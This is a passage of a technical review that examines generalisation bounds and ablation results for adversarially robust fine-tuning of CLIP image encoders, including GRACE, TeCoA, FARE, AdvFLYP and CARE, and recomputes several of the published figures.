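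This is a more serious problem than the wrong sign. In such a bound, flatness helps a model generalise from training photographs to similar new ones, and the discrepancy term accounts for all the added error from the shift, so the theory gives no reason to expect a flatter model to lose less accuracy on sketches or under attack.

### Three versions of the drift term

The drift term in the main text has no square root, unlike the inequality it comes from. Some PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the root, but they multiply the training loss by a factor greater than 1, and the theorem has no such factor. The version at the end of the supplement's proof omits the division by $n$, so the penalty does not shrink as the number of training images grows.

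That final version, for LoRA, contains another mistake. With noise on the factors $A$ and $B$, the divergence is $(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2)/2\sigma^2$, but the proof equates this with $\|BA\|_F^2/2\sigma^2$. If both factors are the scalar 0.1, the first numerator is 0.02 and the second is 0.0001.

An invented example shows how much the choice of version matters. It assumes a squared drift of 100, a Hessian trace of 100,000 and 1.28 million training images, as in ImageNet. The trace term is 5 at a noise level of $\sigma=0.01$ and 0.05 at $\sigma=0.001$. The table ignores the logarithms, which are negligible here. The row for the standard inequality assumes a loss capped at 10, because that inequality needs a bounded loss and cross-entropy has no upper limit.

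| Form of the drift term | $\sigma=0.01$ | $\sigma=0.001$ | Lowest possible sum of drift and trace terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.39 | 39 | 2.8 |
| Standard inequality, loss capped at 10 | 4.4 | 44 | 8.7 |
| Supplement | 500,000 | 50,000,000 | 3,162 |

A uniform guess over 1,000 classes has a loss of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$, so a bound above 6.9 doesn't guarantee that a model does better than guessing. Only the main text's version of the bound falls below 6.9, and only at a well-chosen noise level. At $\sigma=0.001$, the drift term alone is more than five times that threshold.

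With the main text's version, the lowest possible sum has a simple form:

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n}}$$

Halving the distance from the pretrained weights lowers the bound as much as dividing the trace, which measures sharpness, by four. A sharp minimum near those weights can therefore have a better bound than a flat one farther away.

The invented trace of 100,000 is probably much too low. If a Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, its trace is at least $\|H\|_F^2/\lambda_{\max}$. For ordinary fine-tuning, Chopra and colleagues report a root-mean-square eigenvalue of 89. With 88 million weights and a top eigenvalue of 35,000, the trace must be at least 20 million, or 200 million if the top eigenvalue is really 3,500. At the same drift as before, a trace of 20 million raises the lowest sum from 2.8 to about 40. For GRACE, with a root-mean-square eigenvalue of 43 and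 about 10.6 million LoRA parameters, the same calculation gives a trace of at least 1.2 million and a sum of about 10.

A bound that is far too high can still rank models correctly, but the reported measurements don't test whether this one does. The theorem concerns the trace of the Hessian of the worst domain's expected loss, whereas the comparison of fine-tuned models reports the top eigenvalue and Frobenius norm of the Hessian of the training loss. Neither determines the trace, and the curvature on attacked images may be quite different from that of the training loss.

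### How large the discrepancy must be

The standard result behind the discrepancy term, stated for error rates, is that a classifier's error in a new domain exceeds its error in the old one by at most $\tfrac12d+\lambda^*$. Any observed rise in error is therefore a lower bound on that quantity. An attack reduces the accuracy of the ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from 75% to zero, so $\tfrac12d+\lambda^*$ is at least 0.75 for those attacked images. The lower bound is 0.49 for GRACE and 0.28 for TeCoA, which has much lower clean accuracy.

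GRACE's error is about 0.26 on clean photographs and 0.75 under attack. Even the tightest conceivable discrepancy term would therefore be 0.49, which is just the increase in error that the attack causes. The theorem also assumes fixed domains, whereas an attacker computes new perturbations whenever the weights change.

Chopra and colleagues recognise that nobody can compute $d$ for a large network, so they replace it with differences between the class means and covariances of the image features, multiplied by a constant. But distributions with the same mean and covariance can still differ. For example, four equally spaced points on a circle have the same mean and covariance as the whole circle. Two linear classifiers can disagree on half of the circle and on none of the four points, so $d$ is at least 1 even though the proposed bound is zero.

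The constant is also the wrong one, because it limits how far the features move when the weights change, and comparing domains requires a limit on how far they move when the image changes.

### Do weight perturbations imitate distribution shift?

The supplement has a second argument, which does not depend on the bound. GRACE trains against harmful weight perturbations and uses no shifted images. Chopra and colleagues claim that the perturbations can substitute for shifted images because both displace CLIP's features in the same direction. If so, training against the perturbations would also protect against the shift.

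They write that the weight perturbation is parallel to the feature displacement, which can't be literally true. The first has at least thousands of entries per layer and lives in weight space, and the second is a single feature vector. The meaningful comparison is between two feature displacements, and for that they report these averages:

| Change | Cosine similarity to the original features | Distance from the original features |
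|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | 0.35 | 6.61 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.32 | 6.87 |

The numbers in each column are close, but they show only that both changes move the features about equally far. The changes could still move the features in different directions.

The two columns slightly restrict the possible angle between the two displacements. If we treat the averages as a single typical case in which the features keep their length, that length would be about 5.8 (features of length 1 could never be more than 2 apart). Each displacement then has a part opposite to the original feature vector and a part perpendicular to it. The table is compatible with a cosine between the displacements of almost 1 if the perpendicular parts point the same way, 0.33 if they are unrelated, and −0.33 if they are opposite.

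The supplement describes the relation as a strong positive correlation, but the table contains no correlation coefficient, and the accompanying figure shows the features in three dimensions. A direct test would be to compute the cosine between the two displacements for each image and compare it with the 0.33 expected if the directions were unrelated.

Even the equal distances may mean little. The size of the feature displacement depends on the permitted size of the weight perturbation, which the list of hyperparameters omits. Adjusting that size could make almost any kind of perturbation match the distance. The table also omits a baseline distance between two ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same class. V2, Sketch and R contain different pictures, not altered copies of ImageNet photographs, so some of the 6.61 probably comes from comparing two different objects.

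In an ablation, Chopra and colleagues added only the weight perturbations to LoRA fine-tuning, and average OOD accuracy fell by one or two points. If the perturbations were a good substitute for shifted images, accuracy should have risen.

### A bound from cells of similar images

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, take a different route that does connect flatness with shift, at least in a small network. They divide the space of labelled examples into $K$ cells such that the loss varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within each cell. If $M$ is the largest possible loss, the expected loss in the new domain is at most

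$$\hat R_S+M\sum_{i=1}^K\big|p_i^S-p_i^T\big|+2\varepsilon+3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln2+2\ln(2/q)}{n}}$$

where $p_i^S$ and $p_i^T$ are the shares of training and new examples in cell $i$. If a shift only moves examples around inside their cells, the second term is zero and the damage is limited to $2\varepsilon$.

The cells are hard to choose. With 1.28 million images, the last term is about $0.1M$ for 1,000 cells but over $3M$ for a million, which is too large to be useful. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and cells that mix labels have a very large $\varepsilon$, so using 1,000 cells means using one for each class. Every photograph of a crane would then share a cell with every sketch of one and with every attacked version of these images, so $\varepsilon$ would be large for a model that fails under attack.

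Zou and colleagues then bound $\varepsilon$ using a measure of sharpness, the squared length of the weight vector times the Hessian trace:

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

A linear model with score $w\cdot x$ shows why this could work. Let $c$ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The Hessian trace is $c\|x\|^2$ with respect to the weights and $c\|w\|^2$ with respect to the input. Therefore

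$$\kappa=c\,\|w\|^2\|x\|^2$$

which is the curvature in the input multiplied by $\|x\|^2$. For inputs of a fixed length, a small $\kappa$ means that the loss curves little as the input changes. The factor $\|w\|^2$ also makes $\kappa$ immune to the simplest rescaling, in which the weights double and the inputs halve.

The theorem extends this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, where the first layer is random and frozen and only the output weights are trained. It doesn't cover a transformer with twelve trainable blocks. It also multiplies $\kappa$ by a factor that can be as large as the number of training examples, because the average curvature can be low even when the curvature for one example is very high. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no theorem for general networks.

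Their experiments agree with the theory but are easy to explain in other ways. In one, they fit a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and then rotate the true coefficients away from those that generated the training data. A stronger penalty gave a lower $\kappa$ and a smaller rise in test loss. Shrinking the coefficients would produce this by itself. Suppose the true coefficient vector has length 1. A model that has learned it exactly has a squared error of 0 before the rotation and 4 after a rotation of 180 degrees. If the model's coefficients are half that size, its error rises from 0.25 to 2.25. The shrunken model has the lower error after any rotation of more than about 41 degrees, because its predictions are closer to zero.

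The other main test used small networks on handwritten digits rotated by angles from 0 to 75 degrees, with one angle held out for testing. Flatter networks tended to be more accurate on the held-out angle across four training methods, including SWAD. However, the plot combines four held-out angles after rescaling each method's sharpness values, and the main text gives no correlation coefficient.

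Zou and colleagues also show on synthetic data that their bound is tighter than an older one. But with the 500 training points and 1,000 cells they use, the last term of their bound alone is about five times the largest possible loss, so the bound still doesn't constrain the loss.

### A Hessian bound for CLIP adapters

The bound closest to the CLIP setting comes from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CRoFT*. Their method keeps both CLIP encoders frozen and trains a linear layer, called an adapter, after each. They bound the loss in a new domain by a sum that includes the training loss on artificially shifted features, a divergence between the domains and the curvature term

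$$\tfrac12\big|\vartheta^\top H_S(\theta^*)\,\vartheta\big|$$

Here $H_S$ is the Hessian of the loss on the training domain with respect to the adapter weights only, and $\vartheta$ is any weight change up to a given length.

Because the theorem is stated for "any" $\vartheta$, its inequality would have to hold even at $\vartheta=0$, where the curvature term vanishes. Zhu and colleagues presumably meant the term's largest value over all permitted changes $\vartheta$, which would be proportional to the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. Even then, the Hessian is taken at $\theta^*$, the best weights for the training and new domains combined, and not at the weights that training finds, so flattening the trained model need not change it.

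The proof also needs the Hessians in the two domains to be similar, so it splits each one into two parts. One comes from the score of the correct class and depends only on the frozen features, and the other comes from the softmax's normalising sum. Zhu and colleagues argue that the first part dominates if training keeps the second small.

This cannot happen at a minimum of the loss. The correct-class score is a product of image-adapter and text-adapter weights, so its Hessian has the same form as that of a product $ab$, with eigenvalues in pairs of opposite sign. Because a minimum has no negative curvature, the second part must cancel every negative eigenvalue of the first, and so be at least as large.

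The bound also assumes that images of the same class have nearly the same features in both domains. But Zhu and colleagues themselves show a noticeable gap between the features of the two domains in pretrained CLIP. Chopra and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.35 for shifted images, which suggests that the gap is large.

In practice, the loss that should control curvature made little difference to out-of-distribution accuracy. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters for CLIP ViT-B/16 on 40% of the ImageNet classes, with 32 images per class, and tested them on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Mean accuracy was 63.07% with this loss and 62.78% without it, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.5 points.

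## What flattening and other training changes do to accuracy

Correlations across trained models cannot isolate the effect of flatness, because the models also differ in other ways. Researchers can test this effect more directly by adding a flattening step to training, keeping the rest the same and measuring which accuracies change. For robust CLIP models on ImageNet, the closest thing to such an experiment is the ablation of GRACE, the method that Chopra and colleagues built around the three terms of their bound.

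### One training step of GRACE

GRACE freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains only LoRA factors $A$ and $B$ of rank 64. Each step uses 256 photographs:

1. The model classifies the clean photographs, which gives an ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$.
2. PGD produces an attacked version of each photograph.
3. With the attacked images fixed, gradient ascent searches for a harmful low-rank change $B'A'$ to the weights, up to a size limit. The loss of the perturbed model, with weights $W_0+BA+B'A'$, on the attacked images is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}$.
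4. The algorithm collects three embeddings per photograph: the clean one, the attacked one, and the one that the perturbed weights give. A further loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, penalises spread among the three.
5. The algorithm removes $B'A'$ and updates $A$ and $B$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

The third step is a version of adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Ordinary AWP perturbs every layer's weights by the same fraction of their norm. GRACE instead uses the squared-gradient proxy for curvature to set the rank of $B'A'$ in each layer, from 0 to 4. The sharpest fifth of the layers get the highest rank, and the flattest fifth get a rank of zero or close to it. If every layer had rank zero, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}$ would be TeCoA's loss, and GRACE would train on a mixture of clean and attacked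 images.

The perturbation matrices $A'$ and $B'$ are separate from the LoRA factors $A$ and $B$, so they can move the weights in directions that small changes to $A$ and $B$ cannot. Chopra and colleagues nonetheless describe the perturbations as lying in the same subspace as the LoRA updates. The published eigenvalue for GRACE covers only the trainable factors, so it does not quite measure the flatness that GRACE trains for.

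The alignment loss is the volume of the box that the three embeddings span. For embeddings of length 1 it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\sqrt{1+2abc-a^2-b^2-c^2}$$

leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Here $a$ is the cosine between the clean and attacked embeddings, $b$ the cosine between the clean and weight-perturbed ones, and $c$ the cosine between the attacked and weight-perturbed ones. If all three embeddings coincide, the volume is zero, as intended. However, it is also zero whenever the three lie in one plane. With $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, the attack has turned the embedding by 90 degrees and the loss is still zero, whereas three embeddings with cosines of 0.9 have a loss of 0.17. Penalising the distance between each pair would avoid this. In practice GRACE does not seem to end up in such an arrangement, since its attacked embeddings stay fairly close to the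 clean ones.

### What each part contributes

The ablation adds the method's parts to LoRA fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/32. The last row of the table below comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, in which TeCoA also trains LoRA factors. Average OOD accuracy gives half its weight to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and the other half to eight unrelated datasets.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average OOD | Average adversarial |
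|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, clean loss only | 72.8 | 55.0 | 8.2 |
| With embedding alignment | 72.0 | 56.5 | 8.6 |
| With weight perturbation, no layerwise ranks | 71.0 | 53.0 | 17.2 |
| With weight perturbation, layerwise ranks | 72.5 | 54.0 | 22.2 |
| Everything (GRACE) | 74.2 | 57.0 | 22.4 |
| LoRA with TeCoA's loss | 60.0 | 45.0 | 22.5 |

Weight perturbation appears to improve robustness, while embedding alignment appears to improve OOD accuracy. Adding layerwise weight perturbation raises the adversarial score by 14 points and lowers OOD accuracy by one point. Then adding alignment raises OOD accuracy by three points and changes the adversarial score by only 0.2.

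The 14-point gain is not evidence for flatness, though. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pert}}$ is a loss on attacked images, so the arm with weight perturbation is also the first arm trained to classify attacked images. Plain adversarial training would raise robustness too. TeCoA with LoRA (last row) never perturbs the weights, and its adversarial score of 22.5 suggests how large that effect would be.

TeCoA with LoRA is 14 points less accurate than GRACE on ImageNet and 12 points less accurate on OOD images. Weight perturbation might explain that gap, but so might $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$, because TeCoA has no loss on clean photographs. The ablation can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include LoRA with the clean and attacked losses but no weight perturbation.

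The two versions with weight perturbation make a fairer comparison, since both train on attacked images. Layerwise ranks add 5.0 points to the adversarial score, 1.0 to OOD accuracy and 1.5 to ImageNet accuracy, so how the perturbation is spread over the layers seems to matter. But the version without layerwise ranks scores lower than TeCoA with LoRA, which has no weight perturbation. Layerwise ranks may therefore help partly by leaving many layers unperturbed.

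Chopra and colleagues report curvature only for the complete GRACE model in the ablation. That isn't enough to tell whether the layerwise version reaches a flatter minimum than the other version, or whether alignment flattens or sharpens the minimum. The table also has no error bars, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

### Stronger perturbations

A separate set of experiments changes one GRACE setting at a time. By default, the maximum perturbation rank is 4, training attacks are 4/255, the LoRA rank is 64, and the threshold above which a layer counts as sharp is the 80th percentile of curvature.

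| Setting changed | Accuracy on V2, Sketch and R | Robust accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-A and A-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 54.41 | 25.44 | 22.67 |
| Perturbation rank 2 | 54.90 | 23.10 | 21.90 |
| Perturbation rank 8 | 53.90 | 26.80 | 23.30 |
| Training attack 1/255 | 55.20 | 18.70 | 21.40 |
| Threshold 40 | 54.90 | 20.90 | 21.70 |
| LoRA rank 16 | 53.10 | 22.10 | 21.10 |

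Raising the maximum perturbation rank from 2 to 8 increases robust accuracy by 3.7 points and accuracy on natural adversarial images by 1.4 points, but lowers accuracy on V2, Sketch and R by 1.0 point. If larger weight perturbations do produce flatter minima, flatness in this experiment is associated with greater resistance to attack and slightly lower accuracy on those three distribution shifts.

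Strengthening the training attack from 1/255 to 4/255 has the same three effects, so the trade-off is not specific to weight perturbation. The stronger attack gains 8.5 points of robust accuracy for each point lost on shifted images, compared with 3.7 for the perturbation rank. Raising the threshold from 40 to 80 also increases robust accuracy by 4.5 points, which fits the idea that GRACE benefits from perturbing fewer layers.

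The paper understates the average OOD accuracy of three weaker settings, which obscures part of the trade-off. For rank 2, the printed average is 56.50, but its two components, 54.90 and 59.70, average 57.30. The printed averages for the weaker attack and the lower threshold are also too low, by 0.65 and 0.80 points. The default has the best OOD accuracy in each of these comparisons according to the printed averages, but all three weaker settings beat it when the averages are recalculated.

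### Inside the adversarial average

Separating the robust accuracies in the "average adversarial" score from the accuracy on unmodified ImageNet-A and A-Plus photographs changes the ranking:

| Model | Mean of the three robust accuracies | Accuracy on ImageNet-A and A-Plus | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 22.36 | 22.67 | 22.44 |
| PMG-AFT | 22.56 | 10.64 | 19.57 |
| TeCoA | 20.81 | 7.48 | 17.48 |
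| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 25.80 | 8.95 |
| Pretrained CLIP | 0 | 35.30 | 8.82 |

PMG-AFT is 0.2 points ahead of GRACE under attack, although Chopra and colleagues credit GRACE with a 2.87-point lead in adversarial accuracy. That lead comes entirely from unattacked photographs. On the larger ViT-B/16, GRACE does lead under attack, with a mean of 33.3 compared with PMG-AFT's 32.0.

The published average for ordinary fine-tuning, 8.95, is wrong. The four scores are three zeros and 25.80, which average 6.45. Somebody probably mistyped a digit, because 35.80 in place of 25.80 would give 8.95. GRACE's gain over ordinary fine-tuning on this score is therefore 16.0 points, not 13.5.

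GRACE is much less accurate than pretrained CLIP on natural adversarial images. It classifies 20.02% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 32.69% for pretrained CLIP and 22.47% for ordinary fine-tuning. The drop from pretrained CLIP is larger on ViT-B/16, from 50.10% to 31.20%. This is a poor result for a model that the paper describes as having low curvature, low weight drift and stable embeddings, and it is not visible in the composite score.

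There is probably a similar drop in the ablation that the scores don't show. Models trained without attacked images have zero robust accuracy in the main experiments. If that also holds for LoRA with the clean loss, its score of 8.2 implies an accuracy of about 33% on ImageNet-A and A-Plus, compared with 22.67% for GRACE. The rise from 8.2 to 22.4 would then combine a gain of about 22 points under attack with a loss of about 10 points on natural adversarial images.

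### Weight drift

A competing explanation to flatness is that a model keeps its zero-shot abilities if its weights stay close to the pretrained ones. Chopra and colleagues measured weight drift as the length of the change in the weights divided by the length of the pretrained weight vector. They report a correlation of −0.82 between drift and zero-shot accuracy. The table lists the eight models for which they report drift, with each model's mean accuracy on the eight unrelated datasets. Pretrained CLIP scores 59.31% on those datasets.

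| Model | Weight drift | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | 0.08 | 60.40% |
| GRACE | 0.09 | 59.61% |
| TPGM | 0.11 | 58.23% |
| PMG-AFT | 0.13 | 45.18% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 | 57.21% |
| LAAT | 0.41 | 43.46% |
| FARE | 0.43 | 44.66% |
| TeCoA | 0.47 | 38.75% |

TPGM limits how far the weights can move during ordinary fine-tuning. LAAT is adversarial training that ties image features to text.

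These eight pairs give a correlation of −0.71. The published correlation may include other models whose drift the paper does not report. Two of the eight pairs fit the trend badly. PMG-AFT stays close to its pretrained weights but loses 14 points of zero-shot accuracy, almost as much as FARE, which drifts more than three times as far. Ordinary fine-tuning drifts nearly as far as FARE but loses only 2 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that every method with a drift above 0.30 loses more than 15%.

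The accuracies fall into two groups that have little to do with distance. TeCoA, FARE, LAAT and PMG-AFT, the adversarially trained models other than GRACE, score between 39% and 45%. The rest score between 57% and 60%. Membership of the first group has a correlation of −0.97 with zero-shot accuracy. A good grouping is easy to find after seeing the numbers, so this is only weak evidence that how a model trains matters more than how far it moves.

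The ViT-B/16 results fit the drift explanation even less well. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised mean zero-shot accuracy from 64.92% to 71.48%, which matched GRACE and beat every other method in the comparison. The paper gives no drift values for these models.

Drift better explains the gap between WiSE-FT and ordinary fine-tuning, which lie on the same line through weight space if WiSE-FT averages this fine-tuned model with the pretrained one. WiSE-FT drifts less and is 10 points more accurate on natural adversarial images. But GRACE has almost the same drift as WiSE-FT and is 13.5 points less accurate on those images, so low drift alone is not enough to preserve accuracy.

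### Low-rank training

GRACE's OOD accuracy might come from LoRA, which limits how fine-tuning can change each weight matrix. The comparison with TeCoA partly supports this. Switching TeCoA from full fine-tuning to LoRA raised its ImageNet accuracy from 52.54% to 60.0% and its average OOD accuracy from 37.96% to 45.0%. The OOD gain closes 7 points of the 19-point gap between TeCoA and GRACE. The switch also raised TeCoA's adversarial score from 17.48 to 22.5, which eliminates GRACE's lead on that measure.

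LoRA brought no such benefit when training used no attacked images. Switching ordinary fine-tuning to LoRA lowered OOD accuracy from 56.59% to 55.0% and ImageNet accuracy by 2 points. Perhaps adversarial training damages the pretrained features more, so LoRA's limits on weight changes prevent more damage there.

Raising the LoRA rank in GRACE from 16 to 64, which gives training more freedom to change the weights, increased accuracy on V2, Sketch and R from 53.10% to 54.41%, zero-shot accuracy from 58.10% to 59.61% and robust accuracy from 22.10% to 25.44%. This suggests that the low-rank restriction is not what protects the features, since loosening it would then be expected to reduce accuracy. Rank 64 is still well below full rank, however, so accuracy could fall at some higher rank.

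### Stable embeddings

Chopra and colleagues also asked how far the average embedding of a class moves when the images change. For each class they averaged the embeddings of 100 ordinary photographs, 100 shifted images and 100 attacked images, and computed the cosines between the averages:

| Model | Cosine, ordinary to shifted | Rise in local dimension, shifted | Cosine, ordinary to attacked | Rise in local dimension, attacked |
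|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.84 | 2.7 | 0.48 | 6.5 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.57 | 5.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.78 | 4.7 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| GRACE | 0.89 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 2.5 |

Local dimension describes how a class's embeddings fill the space around each of them. If $r_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour and $k=20$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}$$

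On a thin curve, the nearest neighbours are much closer than the twentieth neighbour, so the logarithms are large and negative and the estimate is low. In a high-dimensional cloud, nearly all twenty neighbours are about equally far away, so the estimate is high. If the estimate rises under attack, the attack is scattering the embeddings in many directions instead of moving them together.

Embedding stability matches accuracy on shifted images better than flatness does. In five of the six pairs of models, the model with the higher cosine for shifted images is also more accurate on V2, Sketch and R. The top eigenvalue matches the order of accuracy in only two pairs. In the pair where the cosine fails, GRACE has more stable embeddings than ordinary fine-tuning but is 1.6 points less accurate. Under attack, the order of the cosines also matches the order of robust accuracy, except that WiSE-FT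 and ordinary fine-tuning both score zero despite differing in stability.

This result is unsurprising, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing its embedding with those of the captions. An attack that moves the embeddings of a class a long way is almost certain to lower accuracy. Stability is therefore close to a measure of accuracy under attack, whereas curvature is a separate property. The result also rests on only four models, as the eigenvalue result did.

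It is unclear how the cosines of 0.78 to 0.91 were calculated. The supplement's formula takes the dot product of the two class averages without rescaling them to length 1, which gives the average cosine over all pairs of one ordinary and one shifted image. But the supplement elsewhere gives 0.35 for the cosine between ordinary and shifted features, so the higher values make more sense if the calculation did rescale the averages. If so, the cosines don't reflect how widely the images of a class scatter around their average, and only the local dimension does.

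The ablation is better evidence than these correlations that stable embeddings help, because some of its arms differ only in the alignment loss. Adding that loss raised OOD accuracy by 1.5 points on its own and by 3.0 points on top of weight perturbation. It is unknown how much of this gain came through curvature.

### Training on web images

Several recent methods improve robust CLIP models without any attempt to flatten the minimum. Xing and colleagues' AdvFLYP changes the training data and the objective. It replaces ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from the web, which resemble CLIP's original training data, and keeps CLIP's original task of matching images to texts. The attacker perturbs all 256 images in a batch together to disrupt the matching as much as possible. The image encoder learns to match the perturbed images to their texts, while the text encoder stays frozen.

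The full version has two extra penalties. One keeps the matching probabilities for attacked images close to those for clean images and to those of the original CLIP. The other does the same for the embeddings. With ViT-B/32 and attacks of 1/255, the two penalties have different effects on the mean over 14 datasets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% |
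| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% |
| With the probability penalty | 53.86% | 37.40% |
| With the embedding penalty | 57.50% | 35.01% |
| With both | 55.84% | 37.74% |

The embedding penalty adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy and almost no robustness. Embedding alignment in GRACE had a similar effect, although the two experiments used different losses, training data and attack strengths. This agreement between independent experiments is probably the best evidence that stable embeddings improve accuracy outside the training data.

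Adversarial fine-tuning on web data did not prevent the loss of accuracy on natural adversarial images. The full version of AdvFLYP classified 13.32% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with 12.32% for PMG-AFT and 29.71% for pretrained CLIP. This is evidence against the explanation that such losses occur because ImageNet is too narrow a training set for adversarial fine-tuning, at least when the alternative is a million web images. Adversarial training on far more data, from pretraining onwards, might still avoid the loss.

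On ImageNet, AdvFLYP is less accurate than PMG-AFT by 9 points on clean images and 8 under attack, as expected of a model that has not trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, it is slightly more accurate both on clean images and under attack, by at most 1.5 points. Xing and colleagues give no curvature measurements with these results.

### Captions instead of class names

QT-AFT, from Waseda and colleagues, keeps the ImageNet photographs but replaces the class names with captions of about 50 words written by another vision-language model. Its loss adds a caption-matching term to FARE's distance from the original embedding. Because a caption mentions colours, textures and backgrounds as well as the main object, the attacker should have to disturb all of these, and the encoder should learn to protect them.

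Using captions instead of class names in the same loss shifts robustness from the training classes towards other images. With ViT-B/16 and attacks of 4/255, captions lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 58.0% to 51.9% and robust accuracy from 26.9% to 19.6%. On 16 other datasets, they raised mean clean accuracy from 49.7% to 51.6% and mean robust accuracy from 23.3% to 25.8%.

The gain on shifted ImageNet images is smaller and appears only under attack. Replacing class names with captions hardly changes clean accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but it raises robust accuracy from 22.8% to 25.2% on ImageNet-R and from 16.9% to 17.6% on ImageNet-Sketch. For the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT has the highest mean clean accuracy of three methods but the lowest mean robust accuracy. This low ranking is due to one medical dataset, PCAM, on which FARE scores exactly 48.0% with and without an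 attack. FARE probably gives the same answer for every PCAM image, in which case no attack can lower its score. When PCAM is excluded, QT-AFT also has the highest mean robust accuracy.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, also combine captions with a frozen copy of the original encoder. Their matching term contrasts the right caption with only the most similar wrong one in the batch. They report better robustness than earlier methods in classification, image captioning and question answering.

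The main comparisons in Waseda and colleagues include neither curvature nor ImageNet-A, but the caption experiment shows that the text used in training can move robust accuracy by several points, in opposite directions for ImageNet and other datasets. Anyone who predicts robustness from flatness would have to explain why the same change in curvature has opposite effects on ImageNet and those datasets.

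### Merging two robust models

Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, train two image encoders side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and one with FARE's. Each also has a term that pulls its outputs on clean images towards the other's. A third model, CARE, receives no gradient updates of its own. After every step it moves slightly towards the average of the other two:

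$$\theta_{\text{CARE}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{CARE}}+0.001\cdot\tfrac12\big(\theta_{\text{TeCoA}}+\theta_{\text{FARE}}\big)$$

With ViT-B/32 and AutoAttack at 4/255, the results were as follows. The other datasets number 13 and include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 57.8% | 28.6% | 40.7% | 23.0% |
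| FARE | 52.7% | 19.1% | 47.6% | 23.5% |
| CARE | 61.1% | 25.4% | 49.1% | 25.6% |

CARE has the best clean accuracy on both ImageNet-R (54.8%, compared with 46.3% for TeCoA and 50.6% for FARE) and ImageNet-Sketch (34.8%, compared with 28.9% for TeCoA and 29.8% for FARE). It trails TeCoA only on attacked ImageNet photographs, but with ViT-L/14 it leads there too.

CARE may be flatter than the models it merges, since weight averaging found flat minima in SWAD, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure its flatness. Their theory includes a Hessian, but it is the Hessian of the term that compares the two models' outputs. They use it to show that this term pulls the two sets of weights together, but only along directions that change the outputs.

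Without a reported result for the running average of a single model, the benefit of averaging can't be separated from the benefit of combining two kinds of training. Measuring the sharpness of TeCoA, FARE, their running averages and CARE on the same robust loss would be a good test of whether flatness also helps explain the differences in accuracy.

### GRACE beside the other methods

GRACE and CARE have the same robust accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/32, about 25.4%, but GRACE's clean accuracy is 13 points higher. Training length may account for some of the gap, since GRACE trains for 50 passes through ImageNet and CARE trains for two (20,000 steps of 128 images).

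The baselines also differ between the two studies. TeCoA's robust accuracy is 28.6% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments and 24.40% in Chopra and colleagues', even though the first figure comes from the full AutoAttack and the second from only one of its four attacks. The first test used 1,000 images, so its standard error is about 1.4 points, too small to explain the gap. A TeCoA model at 28.6% would be more robust than GRACE at 25.44%. GRACE's advantage would then be its clean accuracy, and the claim that its flatter minimum also makes it more robust than TeCoA depends on a weak TeCoA baseline.

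GRACE's robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and a stronger attack can lower it sharply, as results for another method, TGA-ZSR, show. TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to attend to the same image regions as the original CLIP. In tests by Xing and colleagues at 1/255, its mean robust accuracy was 37.93% under ten steps of PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack. Nguyen and colleagues retrained it and found no such collapse, so a fault in one implementation may be the cause.
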